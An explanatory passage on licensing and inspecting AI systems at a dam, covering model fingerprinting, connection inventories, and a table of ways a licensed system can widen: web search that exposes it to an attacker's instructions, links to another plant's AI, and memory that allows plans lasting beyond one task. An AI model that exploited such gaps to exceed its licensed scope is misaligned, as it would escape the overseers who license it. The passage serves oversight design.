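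An inspector who licensed an AI for a particular dam would also have to check the installation. The dam must use the same model that the inspector tested. If the utility runs the model itself, a digital fingerprint of the model's file can confirm this. A utility that rents the model over the internet would need the supplier's word, or special hardware, to show that nobody had replaced it. The inspector would then list all the model's accounts, tools and network connections, and find out which people and machines act on its output.

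### How a licensed system can widen

A system that was narrow on the day of the inspection can become broader through small changes, each with a sensible purpose:

| Change | What looks the same | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a newer model | The name, the screen and the instructions | Abilities that nobody at the dam has tested |
| An engineer adds web search | The model | Learning about other subjects, and reading an attacker's instructions |
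| A technician links it to the solar AI | Both models | A route for an intruder from one plant to the other |
| A manager lets it keep notes between tasks | The model and its tools | Plans that last longer than one task |
| Staff use it for other work | The whole system | Influence over decisions outside the licence |

A licence could stop many of these changes by listing what the system may contain and connect to, and forbidding everything else. Network equipment could block any connection not on the list. Any change to the model would suspend the licence until someone had tested the new version. This would be a small burden for a forecaster that changes once a year. But if a supplier improves an assistant every few weeks, the utility using it would have to either pay for constant testing or keep an old model while its competitors switched to newer ones, which would give it a strong reason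 to ask for a looser licence.

Requiring a new inspection only after a "significant" change would be cheaper, but it would encourage companies to split a large change into small ones. If an agent gained web search in March, a memory in June and an account on the dam's control system in September, each step might look too minor to report. The regulator would have to compare the system with the version it originally licensed as well as the previous one.

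Even that comparison would miss changes outside the system. Suppose an engineer copies the licensed forecaster's output into a general assistant every morning, asks it how far to open the gates and follows its advice. The forecaster would still pass every inspection, because its fingerprint and connections have not changed, but a general AI would now be helping to run the dam.
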